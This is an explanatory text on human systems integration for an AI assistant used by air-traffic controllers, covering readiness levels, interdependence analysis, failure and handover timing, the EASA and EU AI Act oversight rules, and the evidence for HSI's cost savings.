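A decision in one domain often causes trouble in another. Suppose a controller can handle 12 aircraft alone and 18 with the assistant. A centre with 120 aircraft could then cut a shift from ten controllers to seven. If the assistant fails, those seven can handle only 84 aircraft, leaving 36 without a controller. The centre has to keep three people in reserve, accept less traffic, or have a neighbouring centre ready to help.

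The Department of Defense sets its HSI policy in a 2022 instruction, and a related directive instructs programmes to start planning for HSI early. The process around these documents is changing, and in January 2026 the department replaced its long-standing procedure for setting military requirements, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. NASA's 2021 HSI handbook has six domains, including equipment maintenance and support, which matters a great deal to a crew that can't get help from a technician on site. Almazrouei, Camelia and colleagues (2025) note in *Human factors integration in complex systems* that INCOSE's 2023 systems engineering handbook explicitly covers HSI, and that INCOSE wants the work to start early and continue throughout development.

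### Human readiness levels

Engineers often rate new technology by its technology readiness level, from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system in use. A high rating doesn't mean that people can use the technology. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes an Army system whose engineers had not fully analysed the users' tasks, had made key functions hard to use and had set no requirement that soldiers be able to carry it.

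In 2021 HFES published a matching scale of nine human readiness levels, which rate how ready a system is for people to use safely and effectively. The Department of Defense adopted the scale in August 2025.

| Human readiness levels | Phase | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Research and requirements | It knows the relevant human abilities and limits, and has written requirements based on them |
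| 4–6 | Demonstration | It has compared designs, then tried prototypes with users in increasingly realistic simulations |
| 7–9 | Full testing and use | Representative users have tested the finished system in real conditions, and the team monitors how they do in service |

DoD (2025) recommends that the two scales rise together. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* explains that at level 4, for example, engineers test components in a laboratory while human factors specialists use models and tests of part of the task to compare design concepts. If the controllers' assistant had a technology level of 7 and a human level of 3, its software would work on live traffic but no controller would have tried it.

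A gap like that is a useful warning to a manager who has no time to read test reports. But Handley (2025) points out in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard doesn't set out a process for producing the evidence behind the number. The standard relies on each organisation's existing policies, so a careless organisation could award itself a high level after weak tests.

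### Watching the work

The team first has to learn how controllers work now. SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from an EU-funded aviation project, offers a simplified method for people with little human factors training. Users divide the work into tasks and subtasks, decide which the person and the machine should do, and then look for risks in the proposed design. The consortium hopes to get 80% of the benefit for 20% of the cost, and warns that the method won't ensure safety by itself.

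The team also needs to observe what people actually do, which Boy calls the activity, because written procedures cover only the task. An observer might notice that a controller gives extra room to a pilot who sounds unsure on the radio. This isn't in any procedure, and an assistant that works only from radar and flight plans would propose a tighter turn.

### Mapping who depends on whom

Next, the team has to work out how controller and assistant rely on each other. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson and colleagues describe how to do this with an interdependence analysis. The designers divide the work into parts and rate whether each party could do each part alone, alone but unreliably, only with help, or not at all. They then rate whether the other party's help is necessary, or would make the work faster or more reliable.

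For the assistant, part of the analysis might look like this.

| Part of the work | What the assistant can do | What the controller can add | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a conflict | Predict the paths of aircraft that follow their flight plans | Knowledge that a pilot has just asked to avoid a storm | The controller can enter the pilot's request in one step |
| Choose a turn | Compare many turns quickly | A plan to move a third aircraft | The display shows each proposed turn before the assistant sends it |
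| Send the turn | Send it to aircraft with a data link | Radio contact with the others | The display marks aircraft that the assistant can't reach |
| Check that the aircraft turns | Compare its track with the instruction | A question to the pilot | An alert sounds if the aircraft doesn't start turning in time |

A designer using Fitts's list would probably assign conflict detection to the machine and stop there. The interdependence analysis also produces requirements for the display and controls, because each requirement comes from something one party needs from the other. Johnson and colleagues sort these requirements into observability, predictability and directability, which also appear throughout the joint activity heuristics.

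Johnson's team used the method to prepare for a 2013 competition in which operators controlled simulated disaster-response robots over a poor connection, and the team finished first. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the success was due to the method and how much to the programmers' skill.

### Trying designs with operators

Before fixing the requirements, the team should try several very different designs. One version of the assistant might propose turns, another might only criticise the controller's own plan, and a third might handle all the aircraft above a certain height. Flemisch and colleagues call this approach human systems exploration and contrast it with experiments. In an exploration, a few users try many rough designs, sometimes with a hidden person standing in for software that doesn't exist yet. An experiment then tests one or two designs with many more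 users. Exploration makes the team less likely to perfect a bad idea, but a few keen volunteers may like a design that their colleagues couldn't work with.

Once the team has a promising design, Boy's PRODEC method (from "procedural" and "declarative") can guide its development. The team first writes down the procedures that experts follow, then uses them to derive the functions, resources and structure that the system needs. It builds a prototype and watches experts use it in a simulator. It then revises both the procedures and the prototype based on what the experts did, and repeats the cycle.

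*The machine as a partner* reports how the French project MOHICAN used PRODEC to develop a virtual assistant for fighter pilots. The researchers used pilots' accounts of missions to identify 21 functions, such as acquiring information, and proposed how to divide the work. Three pilots then flew five rounds of simulated missions, each harder than the last, while the researchers upgraded the assistant.

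After the first round, the researchers found that the pilots needed reminders of the safe altitude and heading. Nobody had planned for these, so the researchers added them to the next version. Pilots trusted the assistant to give these reminders when the mission was easy, but their trust fell sharply when it became difficult. A team that tested the controllers' assistant only in light traffic could therefore badly overestimate how much controllers would rely on it on a busy day.

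*The machine as a partner* calls PRODEC a work in progress. The project shows that the cycle can uncover a missing function, but the researchers didn't compare the cycle with another design method, which might have uncovered the function sooner.

### Testing failures and hand-backs

Some requirements need a number. Suppose two aircraft at the same height fly straight towards each other at 480 knots each, and controllers must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart. The gap between them shrinks by 16 nautical miles a minute. If the assistant fails when they are 32 miles apart, the controller has 27 miles, or about 101 seconds, before they are less than 5 miles apart.

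Suppose simulator tests show that a controller needs 60 seconds to understand the situation and 15 seconds to give an instruction and hear the pilot repeat it, and that the aircraft then needs 40 seconds to move far enough aside. The total of 115 seconds is too long. If the assistant hands over unresolved conflicts at 48 miles, the controller has about 161 seconds, which is 46 more than needed. The team can write this distance into the requirements, but the assistant can still fail suddenly after the planned handover point. For that case, it needs a backup that keeps working, or the centre has to keep aircraft further apart.

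Five measures cover most of what the team needs to know.

| Measure | How to take it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Joint performance | Give the same traffic to controllers alone, the assistant alone and both together, and compare conflicts and delays | A good average can hide a rare, disastrous error |
| Performance during machine failure | Make the assistant stop, or propose a bad turn, without warning | Participants who expect a failure stay more alert |
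| Time to regain control | Measure how long controllers take to work as well as they normally do without help | A fast first reaction may be a poor one |
| Workload | Ask controllers to rate their effort, and record heart rate and eye movements | Low workload may mean that they have stopped paying attention |
| Unaided skill | Test the same controllers without the assistant before its introduction and regularly afterwards | Light practice traffic makes skill look better than it is |

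MOHICAN used several of these measures. Eye trackers helped the researchers tell whether pilots had processed the assistant's information, and heart rates largely matched an index that estimated workload from the pilot's activity and the situation. Expert pilots judged the missions by whether the crew completed the task, managed fuel and time, and kept risk at an acceptable level.

Small tests can find design faults but can't show that a problem is rare. If controllers regain control in time after all 15 simulated failures, the true rate of late recoveries could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 simulated failures without a late recovery. Both figures assume independent trials. One person's trials are related, so three people who each face five failures provide less information than 15 people who each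 face one.

The team should therefore keep measuring once the assistant is in service. It could record every rejected turn and late recovery, and agree beforehand what to do if the figures get worse. For example, if controllers' unaided scores fall below a set limit, the centre could schedule more work without the assistant. These records also help the centre check whether the conditions for taking the task back are met, provided someone also tests the manual equipment.

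### What do European regulators require?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes human-AI cooperation from collaboration in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. In cooperation, the AI system helps a person reach their own goal, and the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. In collaboration, the person and the system work on a problem together, share an understanding of the situation, and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they go.

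The controllers' assistant would cooperate if it resolved only conflicts between cruising aircraft and reported each turn. It would collaborate if the controller could say "I need the northern route clear" and the two then worked out who would move which aircraft. Collaboration needs much better communication, so EASA sets additional design objectives for it. Hoc's definition of cooperation would cover both, while *The machine as a partner* distinguishes cooperation from collaboration by whether the parties share an interest. An engineer therefore has to check which definition a contract uses.

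EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, contains the agency's first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. The proposal was a consultation draft, so it did not yet bind developers, but it showed them what evidence EASA was likely to want.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something is wrong, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and bring the system to a safe stop. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

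These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and the later one applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly, by requiring the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when making aviation rules. Article 14 would therefore apply to the controllers' assistant through those rules.

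Article 14 resembles much of the advice from human factors research, but it describes what overseers must be able to do without setting a test of whether they can do it. A provider could add a stop button, a manual and a warning about over-reliance, and still leave a controller too little time to use them. Measuring how well controllers perform during a failure and how long they take to regain control would give much better evidence of effective oversight than a list of features. It would also help to show whether they had meaningful human control.

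### What if the system keeps learning?

Test results apply only to the version tested. If the assistant keeps learning from live traffic, it may behave differently a month later, and the controllers' experience of it may no longer apply. *The machine as a partner* calls the certification of learning systems a major problem, because certifiers want an unambiguous account of all the software, which developers can't give for a neural network.

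Regulators can avoid part of the problem by approving only a fixed version. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that learn during development and then stay frozen, but not those that learn in service. Regulators can also approve some changes beforehand. Under the AI Act, a system doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and the original assessment covered. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers submit a plan for later changes along with the device.

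The developers still have to find out what an update changes for the user. Suppose they replay 10,000 recorded conflicts through the old and new versions of the assistant, and the two propose different turns in 300. Controllers could review those 300 and try a sample in the simulator, which takes much less time than repeating every test. Some of the new turns may be safer but still surprise a controller who has learned to expect the old ones. The centre should therefore tell controllers what has changed and, when the changes are large, repeat the failure tests.

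Recorded traffic can't show how controllers will respond to the new version, because they would have acted differently if that version had been running. The whole system also changes even when the software doesn't, as controllers lose practice, new staff arrive and airlines open new routes. A centre that never updates its assistant therefore still needs to repeat the tests from time to time.

### Does HSI save money?

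Supporters of HSI often cite the Comanche, a US Army helicopter. Almazrouei and colleagues repeat the claim that the programme spent $75 million on HSI and avoided $3.29 billion in costs, a return of 44 to 1. They also report a return of 22 to 1 for design improvements to the Apache Longbow helicopter and 33 to 1 for a reconnaissance vehicle.

The Comanche is a poor example because the Army cancelled it in 2004, before it entered service, so most of the avoided costs were for a fleet that never existed. The other figures also depend on an estimate of what would have happened without HSI. A US Air Force handbook puts the cost of HSI at 2% to 4.2% of the cost of buying a system and the return at up to 40 to 60 times that. The highest figures imply savings of about two and a half times the system's purchase price. That could happen only if HSI removed a huge share of the cost of running the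 system, so such a return is not a sound basis for a budget.

Almazrouei and colleagues add that strong leadership and mature HSI practices helped the US programmes succeed, so another organisation may not get the same results. Published successes are also a small, selective sample. In *The F119 Engine*, Liu, Valerdi and colleagues (2014) found little documentation of successful HSI within systems engineering. Safety benefits are even harder to quantify. According to a National Academies text, analysts can estimate what an avoided accident would have cost, but can't easily say how much human factors work did to prevent it.

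Two studies compared programmes instead of collecting success stories. Algarín (2016), in *Human Systems Engineering and Program Success*, counted HSI-related words in 546 documents from 16 US weapons programmes. Programmes whose documents had more words about manpower, personnel and training tended to have fewer schedule breaches, but also a higher risk of overspending by one measure. The word list also included common words such as "management" and "operational", which are weak evidence that anyone practised HSI. Algarín acknowledges that the models had weak predictive power.

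In *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, Ratanaphruks (2026) used public sources to score ten US defence software programmes on signs of user involvement, such as contract type and frequent trials with soldiers. Programmes with higher scores tended to have better results for users. However, newer programmes tended to use the contracts that earned high scores, and there had been less time for their problems to come to light. This could produce the same pattern even if user involvement made no difference, and Ratanaphruks claims only an association.

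One case in the study shows how the benefit could arise. Soldiers found an Army intelligence system so hard to use that they preferred commercial alternatives, and the Army later brought in a new vendor and more modern development practices. Earlier trials with soldiers would probably have revealed the problem while it was cheaper to fix. But the case doesn't show how often such trials pay for themselves, and many find only small faults.

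Companies may also do much less HSI than their policies suggest, which makes its effect harder to measure. Almazrouei and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a company that develops missiles and guided weapons. They found little formal training, few human factors requirements in project specifications, and inconsistent involvement of the people who would use the weapons. Costs and deadlines added to the resistance to HSI. If a programme like this ran late, we could learn very little from its record about what HSI can do, even if its documents mentioned HSI throughout.
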